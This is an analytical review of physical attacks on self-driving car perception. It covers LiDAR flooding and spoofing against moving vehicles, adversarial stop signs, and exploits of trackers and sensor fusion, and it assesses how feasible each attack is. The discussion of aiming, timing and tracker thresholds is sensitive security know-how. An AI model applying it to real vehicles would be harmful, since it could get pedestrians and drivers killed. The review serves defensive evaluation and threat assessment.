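Several LiDAR papers describe attackers who would need to do much more than the researchers did in their tests. Sun and colleagues assume that attackers can fire at passing cars from the roadside or from a vehicle in the next lane, but Sato and colleagues list Sun's experiment as having a range of 5 metres and no moving target. Cao and colleagues performed their 2019 laser experiments indoors. These tests are good evidence of how a LiDAR responds to false pulses that reach it, but they don't show whether an attacker could deliver the pulses to a car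 in traffic.

### Attacking a LiDAR at 60 km/h

Sato and colleagues set out to test this. Many of them had worked on the 2023 measurements of newer LiDARs, so they already had attacks that worked on stationary sensors. They still had to work out how to deliver those attacks to a moving sensor.

Their system first has to find the victim's LiDAR. Earlier researchers had trained a detector to recognise the sensor's shape in ordinary camera images. When Sato and colleagues tested that approach, it found the LiDAR every time at 5 metres and never at 10. They used an infrared camera instead, which picks up the light the LiDAR emits. In static indoor tests, this located three different LiDARs in at least 90% of attempts at up to 20 metres.

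The system then follows the LiDAR from frame to frame while a motor turns the device towards it. The researchers tested the tracking separately by pushing a LiDAR on a cart towards the camera at about 8 km/h. The best method located it correctly in 95% of frames overall, but in only 55% when it was 2 to 4 metres away.

Even perfect tracking leaves an aiming error, because the motor moves in steps of 0.088 degrees. It may be off by half a step, or about 8 cm at 100 metres, which is more than the width of a 5 cm opening. To allow for this, the researchers widened the laser beam to cover at least 100 times the area used in earlier attempts on moving targets.

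In the driving tests, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR along a private road, making four runs at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. A pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane, and the attack device stood 10 metres from the pedestrian. The device aimed at the car from up to 110 metres away, but the researchers measured success only once the car had reached its intended speed, 70 metres from the pedestrian. The often-quoted 110 metres is therefore the aiming range, and the measurements of success begin roughly 80 metres from the device.

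The researchers tried two attacks that hide objects. The first, the flooding attack from 2023, needs no synchronisation with the LiDAR. The second, an adaptive version, floods the LiDAR only while it scans the direction of the object, which lets the attack overcome pulse fingerprinting. They tested each attack on a different LiDAR and detector. The results below are for 60 km/h and include how often the same detector missed the pedestrian without an attack.

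| Distance from car to pedestrian | Flooding: success | Missed without attack | Adaptive flooding: success | Missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

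From 30 to 20 metres, just before the car would have to brake, the detector missed the pedestrian 96% of the time under the flooding attack and never missed them without it. The paper's headline figure of at least 96% up to the braking distance comes from this result, which applies to one detector and one LiDAR without pulse fingerprinting.

The adaptive attack did much worse near the braking distance. Its 50% success rate from 30 to 20 metres is about what one would expect without an attack. Closer than 10 metres, the reported success rate is below the miss rate without an attack, which is hard to explain if the two figures measure the same thing. The clear evidence for this attack comes from 70 to 40 metres. Sato and colleagues attribute its later failures mainly to the device not firing because it missed the LiDAR's light during some scans.

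The samples are also small. At 60 km/h, a car covers 10 metres in 0.6 seconds, enough time for about six scans at ten scans a second. Four runs give about 24 scans for each row of the table, so a single scan changes the success rate by about four percentage points. The differences between 85%, 96% and 100% are therefore less reliable than the broad pattern.

### Why speed made little difference

Sato and colleagues found no clear loss of success at higher speeds, which seems surprising after the calculation with the 1.5-metre window. That calculation assumes a beam that stays still while the car drives through it. A device that turns to follow the car has to keep up with how fast the car's direction changes, which is

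$$\omega = \frac{v\,h}{d^2 + h^2},$$

where $d$ is the distance along the road and $h$ is the distance to the side. Suppose the LiDAR's path is 3.5 metres to the side of the device. At 60 km/h, its direction changes by about 0.3 degrees a second at 100 metres, 8 degrees a second at 20 metres and 30 degrees a second at 10 metres. A car approaching from far away hardly moves sideways in the device's view, however fast it is going.

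Distance is the problem early in the approach, when the opening is tiny, although its direction is nearly constant. As the opening gets closer it becomes a larger target, but its speed across the view makes it harder to track.

A comparison of beam widths fits this account. At 60 km/h, a single narrow beam removed 99% of the pedestrian's points when the car was 60 to 70 metres away, and two wider beams removed 97%. At 20 to 30 metres, the narrow beam removed only 61%, while the wider ones still removed 97%. The difference matters because fooling the detector seems to have required removing at least 95% of the points. The narrow beam may have done worse at close range because of rapid sideways movement, but also because a nearby pedestrian fills a wider angle and reflects more of the LiDAR's pulses.

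That widening angle limits the adaptive attack, which works at full strength across only part of the LiDAR's view. On one LiDAR, it removed 96% of points across a 20-degree angle, but 58% across 40 degrees and 38% across 60. An angle of 20 degrees spans about 18 metres at 50 metres away, but only 3.5 metres at 10 metres away. Sato and colleagues calculate that the area they attacked was large enough to cover at least 95% of the objects more than 6 metres away in a standard driving dataset.

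### What the high-speed tests leave open

The team also tried to add a false wall in front of the car as it travelled at 60 km/h. They used an older LiDAR with a predictable firing pattern, which this attack requires. On average, they injected 410 points when the wall was less than 10 metres away, 1,016 at 20 to 30 metres and 248 at 50 to 60 metres. These counts don't measure how often a detector would have reported a wall.

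No software controlled the car in any of the 60 km/h tests, so it would be wrong to describe them as tests of a self-driving vehicle. The researchers tested self-driving software separately, on a small platform running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The platform hit an inflatable car at up to 5 km/h when they hid the obstacle, and stopped for a false wall at 15 km/h.

The device also turned only from side to side. Sato and colleagues assumed a flat, straight road and a LiDAR at a known height. On a road that rises by just 1 degree, a LiDAR 100 metres away would be about 1.7 metres higher than expected. They argue that fast driving mostly happens on flat, straight roads and that vertical tracking should be easy to add at low speeds. The first argument is reasonable for a rough estimate of where the attack might work, but many fast roads slope gently.

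The tests also leave a gap at motorway speeds. With the same braking force, a car at 120 km/h needs 80 metres to stop, so an attacker would have to keep the pedestrian hidden until the car was that close. The measurements began at 70 metres and missed the part of the approach that would matter most at that speed.

### Which older limits no longer hold

Sato and colleagues list eight earlier LiDAR spoofing experiments. Five had no moving target. In another, the attacker drove alongside the victim, so the relative speed was zero. In the remaining two, the cars moved at 0.4 and 5 km/h. The longest range was 15 metres. The 2025 tests raised the highest speed twelvefold and the longest range about sevenfold, so claims that LiDAR spoofing works only at close range or against nearly stationary vehicles are out of date.

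*From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), a journal article that follows this work, also covers detecting such attacks. *SLAMSpoof* extended moving tests to localisation by misleading a LiDAR-equipped robot about its position during a long journey. The "long distance" there is how far the robot travelled, not the attacker's range or the speed of a car.

Zhang and colleagues judge that it is still difficult to place a false object less than 5 metres from a modern LiDAR with a robust detector. This limit matters because an object that close could trigger immediate braking. A classification that records only a maximum distance would leave out this limit.

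The new LiDAR results don't extend the range of attacks on other sensors. The tracking method relies on the light that a LiDAR emits, and an ordinary camera emits none. An attacker might find a camera some other way, but the LiDAR test doesn't justify changing the range for camera blinding from 2 metres to 110.

### The same labels with a different reach

The 2020 table gives the camera and LiDAR attacks by Petit and colleagues the same labels for means, attacker knowledge and data dependence: both are grey-box, data-agnostic device attacks. They also had about the same reach in practice. The text gives a distance of 0.5 to 2 metres for the camera attack, and the LiDAR device was only 1 metre from the sensor. The 20 to 50 metres given for the LiDAR attack makes its reach look much longer than it was.

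The adaptive flooding attack contrasts better with camera blinding. Sato and colleagues call it grey-box because the attacker needs only a rough idea of when the LiDAR scans each direction. It also fits the data-agnostic label, because the false pulses replace whatever echoes the LiDAR would have received. The driving test used only one scene, however.

| | Camera blinding | Adaptive LiDAR flooding |
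|---|---|---|
| Means and goal | Device; hides objects | Device; hides objects |
| Attacker knowledge | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Data dependence | Data-agnostic | Data-agnostic |
| Distance from device to sensor | 0.5 to 2 m | Up to 110 m for aiming, about 80 m for measured success |
| Speed in the test | No driving test recorded | 10 to 60 km/h |
| Time within reach at 60 km/h | 0.09 s | 1.8 s at 100% success |

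The car takes 1.8 seconds to go from 70 to 40 metres from the pedestrian, the range in which the attack succeeded in every measured scan. That is 20 times as long as the car would spend in the camera-blinding window. The LiDAR attack would be far more useful to a roadside attacker, even though the two attacks have identical labels. The camera attack might be more useful to someone who could fix a lamp to the victim's car, because a mounted lamp doesn't need the elaborate tracking that the LiDAR attack does.

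### Should a taxonomy measure feasibility?

One reasonable reply is that a taxonomy describes how attacks work, not how far they reach. Equipment improves quickly, but the label for a method can stay correct for years. Injecting false points in step with a LiDAR's firing pattern required knowing that pattern in advance at 5 metres, and it still did when Sato and colleagues tried it at 60 km/h. The white-box label therefore still applies, although a range column from 2020 would now be misleading.

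The reply is fair when people use the taxonomy to organise research, find untested combinations or choose defences. Someone designing a LiDAR that varies its firing pattern needs to know which attacks depend on predicting that pattern. The distance at which an attack was first tested matters little to that designer, especially if a better device could soon exceed it.

The labels are not a fair basis for judging danger. Modas and colleagues use them that way when they call data-agnostic and class-universal perturbations critical because a single one could mislead any classifier of a given sensor type. They also say that attacks with objects pose a very serious threat to autonomous vehicles, and they dismiss white- and grey-box settings as unrealistic. These claims are about what could happen on a road, so they need evidence about distance and speed. The claim about objects has some, because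 several sign tests used a moving car, though only at up to 32 km/h.

Later surveys add some of the missing information. Zhang and colleagues record whether the victim was moving and rate how precisely the attacker controls the error, but their distance entry measures how far the vehicle is from the effect of the attack, such as a false obstacle, rather than from the attacker. Khan, Islam and Hasan record the weather and time of day of physical tests but not speed or range. They find that most studies tested attacks only on stored data or in simulation, and they recommend controlled trials on test tracks.

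Anyone using a classification to judge a threat should add these entries:

- **Range:** the distance from the attacker's device or object to the sensor, with the shortest and longest distances at which the attack worked. The distance to any false object belongs in a separate entry.
- **Speed:** the relative speed of the attacker and the victim, and whether a person or software was driving.
- **Precision:** who or what aimed the device, how it kept time with the sensor, and how many printed or shaped copies the researchers made before one worked.
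- **Baseline:** how often the system failed at the same distance without an attack.

For an attack tested only on stored images, the range and speed entries should read "not tested". Readers could take a blank cell to mean that range and speed don't affect the attack.

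## Judging whether a classified attack would change what a vehicle does

An attack can reach the sensor and fool the detector without changing how the car drives. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues call an attack model-level if it makes a learned model fail, and system-level if it makes the vehicle violate its safety or functional requirements. A model-level attack often has no system-level effect because tracking compensates for brief errors, sensor fusion gives more weight to the other sensors, or the object does not affect the planner's output.

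The planner's role is the easiest to overlook. A car with the stop sign stored in its map can stop at the junction without seeing the sign, so Zhang and colleagues list "no map data" as a condition for attacks on sign recognition. They also note that Apollo may not predict the movement of objects that move too slowly. An attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out could therefore fool a prediction model in the laboratory but have no effect in Apollo.

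### How tracking handles missing frames

A tracker links detections from successive frames into a record of one object, with its position and speed. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts where the object should be in the next frame and then corrects the prediction with the new detection. If the detection is missing, the tracker uses the uncorrected prediction and keeps the object's record.

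Trackers usually create a record of an object only after several consecutive detections and delete it only after several consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports that Apollo's tracker creates a record after 4 detections and deletes it after 6 misses. Autoware.AI uses 3 and 5, and one research tracker uses 4 and 40. At 20 frames a second, an attack that hides an object for half a second would cause 10 consecutive misses, enough for the first two trackers to delete the record but not the third.

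The chance of an unbroken run of successful frames therefore matters more than the success rate per frame. If frames were independent, an attack with a per-frame success rate of $p$ would succeed in $k$ given consecutive frames with probability $p^k$.

| Success per frame | 5 in a row | 10 in a row | 40 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24% | 6% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 1.5% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 45% |

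Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, found that attacks aimed only at detection needed a success rate of over 98% to affect tracking. At about that rate, 40 successes in a row become likely.

A run of successes can also start at any point in the approach. If each frame independently has a 75% chance of success, the chance of ten successes in a row somewhere in 100 frames is nearly 80%. But an attacker hiding a stop sign needs the run to happen at the right moment. If the tracker loses the sign at 40 metres and four detections restore it at 25 metres, a slow car can still stop.

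### Why real frames are not independent

Successive frames show almost the same distance, angle, light and background, so a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. Suppose an attack succeeds in 75% of frames overall, but in 95% of frames that follow a success. The chance of ten successes in a row is then

$$0.75 \times 0.95^9 \approx 0.47,$$

compared with 6% for independent frames. In the extreme case, where the attack either works throughout an approach or fails throughout, the chance is 75%.

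Dependence therefore helps an attacker who needs an unbroken run of successes, and the table above understates that attacker's chances. It also makes failures cluster. With these numbers, an attack that has just failed will fail again in the next frame 85% of the time. This hurts an attacker who needs only one success, such as someone adding a false sign that the car will remember.

The distance at which an attack fails also matters. Many printed patterns work well at long range and poorly close up, so a success rate averaged over the whole approach can obscure a stretch where the attack almost always fails. If the car can still brake in time within that stretch, the average is a poor predictor of whether it will stop.

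### Stop signs in a complete driving system

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested whether published sign-hiding attacks make a car break traffic rules, in what they describe as the first study of the question. Wang also led the later trials on commercial cars. They printed altered stop signs from three published attacks and filmed them from the position of an approaching car, at distances from 45 to 4 metres. They measured how often four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance bands, then used those rates in a driving simulator. The simulated car had a tracker, Apollo's planner and openpilot's speed control.

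Across five pairings of attack and detector, the attacks' average success rate against the detector ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%. None of the attacks made the car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h). Each was tested in ten runs at each speed where the car stopped reliably for a clean sign. The tracker had always registered the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. At 30 mph, for example, that distance is about 15 metres, and between 20 and 15 metres one detector found the clean sign in every frame and the altered sign in 90.4% of frames.

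The highest success rate, 71.2%, also overstates the effect of the attack. It is YOLO v2's average miss rate over the nine distance bands for a sign with RP2 stickers. YOLO v2 never detected the clean sign beyond 20 metres, and its miss rate for that sign, averaged the same way, was 66.4%, so the stickers added about five percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks. Earlier methods had trained their patterns on sign sizes spread evenly over a broad range. The new versions matched the sizes at which a sign would appear from a moving car and concentrated on the critical distances, at which the car could still brake in time. At 25 mph, the redesigned RP2 attack raised the violation rate from 0% to 100%. Its average success against the detector rose only from 71.2% to 87.8%, but within the critical distances it rose from 33.1% to 84.6%.

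The original attacks' violation rate isn't zero for every car. Across different tracker settings and braking forces, one of the original attacks caused violations in 18% of runs on average, and the redesigned version did so in about 98%. With Apollo's tracker settings, the original attack caused violations in 20% of runs under gentle braking and in none under hard braking, because a car that brakes harder can start braking later and has more time to detect the sign.

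It also doesn't hold for every object. In the same simulator, an earlier patch, worn by a pedestrian and not redesigned, led to collisions in about 47% of runs. The rate rose steeply with speed. Against YOLO v3, for instance, it was 0% at 25 mph, 50% at 30 mph and 80% at 35 mph. A faster car has to detect the pedestrian from farther away, where the patch worked better.

The simulator dropped detections at random according to the measured rate, which treats frames as independent. Since real misses cluster, this probably understates how often an attack would delete a track. The samples are also small. An attack that causes violations in 10% of runs would cause none in ten runs about 35% of the time. Even so, the study is good evidence that an attack can have a high success rate against a detector and still have little or no effect on driving.

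### Attacks that use the tracker

Tracking can work against the car. Jia and colleagues designed an attack that shifts an object's detected position for a few frames instead of hiding the object. The tracker treats the shift as real movement and continues the object's track along a false path. On recorded driving videos, this attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time when the attacker altered three frames on average, while attacks aimed only at detection succeeded at most 25% of the time.

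In an experiment on a public driving dataset, Zhang and colleagues found another weakness by switching a nearby vehicle's label from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and discarded the car's record, including its past movement. The new record was too short for the prediction model to use, so the system made no prediction for a vehicle that was in plain view. The attacker doesn't have to control the vehicle's apparent position, but the effect depends on how the tracker handles label changes.

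### When another sensor disagrees

Khan, Islam and Hasan use "early fusion" for systems that join the sensors' raw data and "late fusion" for systems that reconcile the sensors' separate detections. A typical late-fusion rule projects the LiDAR's three-dimensional box onto the image and accepts a match if it overlaps the camera's box by more than a set amount.

Late fusion resists different attacks depending on how it handles an object that only one sensor detects. If the car accepts an object that either sensor detects, an attacker has to fool both sensors to hide an object but only one to add a fake one. If the car accepts only objects that both sensors detect, the reverse is true. An entry of "robust under fusion" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the fusion rule and the attacker's goal.

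Zhang and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only 4 of which had been evaluated under sensor fusion. The success rates of the other 55 may be accurate for the sensor or model tested, but they can't show what a car with several sensors would do.

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked both sensors at once by changing an object's shape. They chose shape because stickers barely affect a LiDAR and nobody had shown that laser spoofing fools a camera-based detector. A dent in a traffic cone, by contrast, changes both how it reflects laser pulses and how it looks in a photograph. The researchers simulated both effects from one digital shape and used gradients to adjust that shape until the fused system missed the object.

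The objects succeeded in more than 91% of cases across three object types and the fusion software of two open-source driving systems, with 100 recorded driving scenes for each object type. On fusion software they were not designed for, their success rate averaged about 75%. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

The physical evidence is narrower. A real LiDAR on a vehicle missed the printed object in 107 of 108 frames. The test of both sensors together used a miniature scene, where the object escaped detection at 85% to 90% of 20 random positions. The collisions happened only in simulation, but they are convincing for that software because the baseline had none.

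The attack needs full knowledge of the fusion software, and Cao and colleagues assume that the attacker can first record images and point clouds on the chosen road. They also consider whether a separate emergency brake, using radar or ultrasonic sensors, would prevent the crash, and reply that such systems often fail to avoid crashes and that a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. That is fair, but if the brake prevented some of the crashes, the attack would have a different system effect, and their 100% crash rate applies only to the configuration they simulated. Khan, Islam and Hasan cite later work by Zhu and colleagues that used objects to interfere with LiDAR, camera and radar together.

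An attacker doesn't always have to fool every sensor. Hallyburton and colleagues manipulated only the LiDAR, but placed the false points so that they stayed consistent with the camera data. Shen and colleagues spoofed GPS at moments when the fusion software relied on it more than on other sensors, and shifted the car's estimated position off the road. Both attacks exploit how the fusion works, so the knowledge entry should cover the fusion rule as well as the sensor.

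Fusion can also depend on timing. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, delaying the LiDAR data by one second caused a fused detector to miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead, although neither sensor's data was false. In 2026, Khan, Islam and Hasan simulated an attack that combined an infrared laser with LiDAR spoofing to create a false object that appeared in both sensors' data. The attack ran entirely in software, so it shows a weakness in the fusion logic but not that anyone could coordinate the two signals on a road.

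### Tracing an error through the vehicle

Zhang and colleagues use an error-propagation graph to combine these considerations systematically. The graph starts with a physical attack, passes through errors in the vehicle's software and ends in a physical consequence such as a collision. Each link represents the condition under which one error causes the next. Six attributes describe the error at each stage.

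| Attribute | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely does the attacker control the error? | Low, medium, high |
| Continuity | How reliably does it recur from frame to frame? | Low, medium, high |
| Intensity | How far does it exceed ordinary faults? | Low, medium, high |
| Moving target | Is the victim vehicle moving? | Yes, no |
| Changing error | Does the error itself change over time? | Yes, no |
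| Distance | How far is the effect, such as a false obstacle, from the victim? | Close, medium, far |

An attack's attributes change along the way according to rules. An attack that succeeds in under 90% of frames has at most medium continuity, but tracking can raise medium continuity to high. The error passes through sensor fusion only if it dominates the combined estimate. An attack can cause hard braking or a collision only if its effect is close to a moving victim vehicle.

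The rule about tracking suits false objects better than hidden ones. A tracker fills in frames where an object goes undetected, which helps the attacker when a false object fails to appear but helps the car when an attack hides a real one. Zhang and colleagues note elsewhere that attacks that remove objects need high continuity because trackers tolerate occasional misses.

The main example is a LiDAR spoofing attack that creates a false vehicle through the mechanism explained earlier. The graph contains two routes from the false points to hard braking.

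In the direct route, a false detection just ahead of the car causes an emergency stop. This route has few steps, but the false vehicle has to appear very close, where modern LiDARs and robust detectors are hardest to fool. Zhang and colleagues consider the route sound in principle but sometimes impractical because of hardware limits.

The second route passes through tracking and trajectory prediction. The attacker creates a false vehicle at medium range and moves it over several frames. The tracker estimates its path, and the prediction software extends that path until it crosses the victim's. If the false vehicle is one lane away, 3.5 metres to the side, and appears to drift towards the victim's lane at 1.75 metres per second, the software would predict that it will reach the middle of that lane in two seconds. The planner might then brake, although nothing has appeared close to the car.

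Zhang and colleagues judge the second route more feasible because existing spoofing techniques can produce a false object that moves and persists. That is reasonable, but the false object must then move consistently instead of appearing close to the vehicle. At ten scans a second, an error of 30 cm between two scans looks like a change in speed of 3 metres per second. The tracker smooths out some of this error, but it can't recover a steady drift from points that jump about at random.

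The effect also depends on the vehicle's software. Apollo uses its learned prediction model only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings, and otherwise relies mostly on the lanes. On a well-marked road, Apollo might assume the false vehicle will stay in its lane. The second route is therefore a well-argued possibility that still needs to be tested on a complete system.

Fifteen specialists reviewed graphs of attack papers that they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six aspects, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty. The graphs are useful for finding the step where an attack would fail, but they can't give the probability that the attack succeeds.

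### What braking systems do with false and missing vehicles

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) studies the last steps of the chain. It simulates a car with automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, and inserts errors directly into the list of detected objects. In 720 runs without inserted errors, the car had no collisions.

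When the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds on a motorway, the car hit it in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared, and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. A false vehicle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs, and in 72.6% of those cases the false vehicle had lasted less than 0.3 seconds. How long an error lasted affected the controllers more than how far an object's perceived position was from its true one.

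In the stop-sign study, the original attacks seldom succeeded near the braking distance, so the tracker retained the sign. Ganiuly and colleagues instead imposed an unbroken gap in detections. Their simple tracker matched detections by position and overlap, and it evidently didn't retain a missing vehicle through the gap. A car whose tracker retained undetected objects for longer might have avoided many of those collisions, but it would also have retained false vehicles for longer.

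The percentages also apply only when the error occurs. If an attack produced a suitable false vehicle in half its attempts, the 41.8% would fall to about 21% per attempt. The researchers chose the errors themselves, so the study can't show that a real attack would produce them.

Ganiuly and colleagues found that some simple safeguards reduced the harm, including requiring a detection to persist briefly before it can trigger emergency braking. A 0.3-second wait would have filtered out most of the false vehicles that caused braking. But it would also delay emergency braking for real obstacles, and a car at 108 km/h travels 9 metres in that time.

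Physical tests of complete systems are still rare. In the 2025 LiDAR trials described earlier, an attack made a small platform running Autoware hit an inflatable car, but at no more than 5 km/h.

### How the automotive standard rates feasibility

Carmakers that follow ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, rate how feasible an attack is. One of the standard's suggested rating methods uses five factors.

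| Factor in ISO/SAE 21434 | What it rates | Nearest entry in the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | How long the attacker needs to find and prepare the attack | None |
| Specialist expertise | How skilled the attacker has to be | None |
| Knowledge of the item or component | How restricted the necessary information is | Attacker knowledge |
| Window of opportunity | How much access the attacker needs, and for how long | No label; range, speed and the attacker's position bear on it |
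| Equipment | How hard the tools are to obtain | No label; the means of attack and the required precision bear on it |

Attacker knowledge corresponds to only one of the five factors, and the scales differ. White-, grey- and black-box describe how much the attacker knows, while the standard's scale describes how hard that knowledge is to get, from public through restricted and confidential to strictly confidential. GPS spoofing is white-box in the 2020 survey, but the signal specification it relies on is public. An attack that relies on a carmaker's network parameters would also be white-box, but those parameters would be at or near the strictly confidential end of the standard's scale.

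Data dependence has no direct counterpart. It affects elapsed time indirectly, because an attacker who uses a data-specific pattern has to prepare again for every junction. An assessor who rates an attack on only one junction would miss this.

Under the standard, the assessor rates the severity of the harm and the feasibility of the attack separately, then combines the two ratings into a risk level. Before making either rating, the assessor uses evidence about tracking, fusion and planning to decide whether the attack can lead to the harm. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues point to two other standards, ANSI/UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800, that address how model errors lead to failures of the whole system.

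### A template for recording an attack

The template below combines the labels with the evidence needed to judge an attack's effect on a vehicle. The right-hand column fills it in for one version of the false LiDAR vehicle, the sparse-car attack by Sun and colleagues, which imitates the few points that a partly hidden car would produce.

| Field | What to record | False LiDAR vehicle |
|---|---|---|
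| Labels | Means, goal, attacker knowledge and data dependence | Device; adds a vehicle; black-box towards the detector; data-agnostic by its tests |
| Object of knowledge | What the attacker knows about the model, the rest of the vehicle and the hardware | Model: nothing, and no queries. Vehicle: nothing for the detector tests, but the prediction route may need knowledge of the fusion and prediction software. Hardware: the LiDAR's firing sequence |
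| Held-out data | Inputs that played no part in preparing the attack | About 15,000 recorded point clouds; some shapes came from the same collection of drives, others from a computer model |
| Test conditions | Physical or on-signal, range, speed, unit and baseline | Mostly digital insertion, with preliminary laser trials at 5 metres and no moving target; over 80% of point clouds with more than 60 points |
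| System effect: continuity | Success over consecutive frames, and the tracker's settings | Not established, because the success rate covers separate scenes |
| System effect: fusion | Other sensors in the test, and the rule for combining them | None; the detectors used LiDAR alone |
| System effect: driving | What the car did, with and without the attack | Not established; direct braking needs a very close object, and the route through prediction is untested |

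The 80% shows that the shapes work in many different scenes, so it does not belong in the continuity row, even though it looks like a rate per frame. Continuity requires the same false vehicle to persist from one scan to the next as the car moves. To fill the last three rows, researchers would have to run the spoofing attack on a moving car with several sensors and its normal tracking and planning software, then compare its braking with the same drive without the attack.
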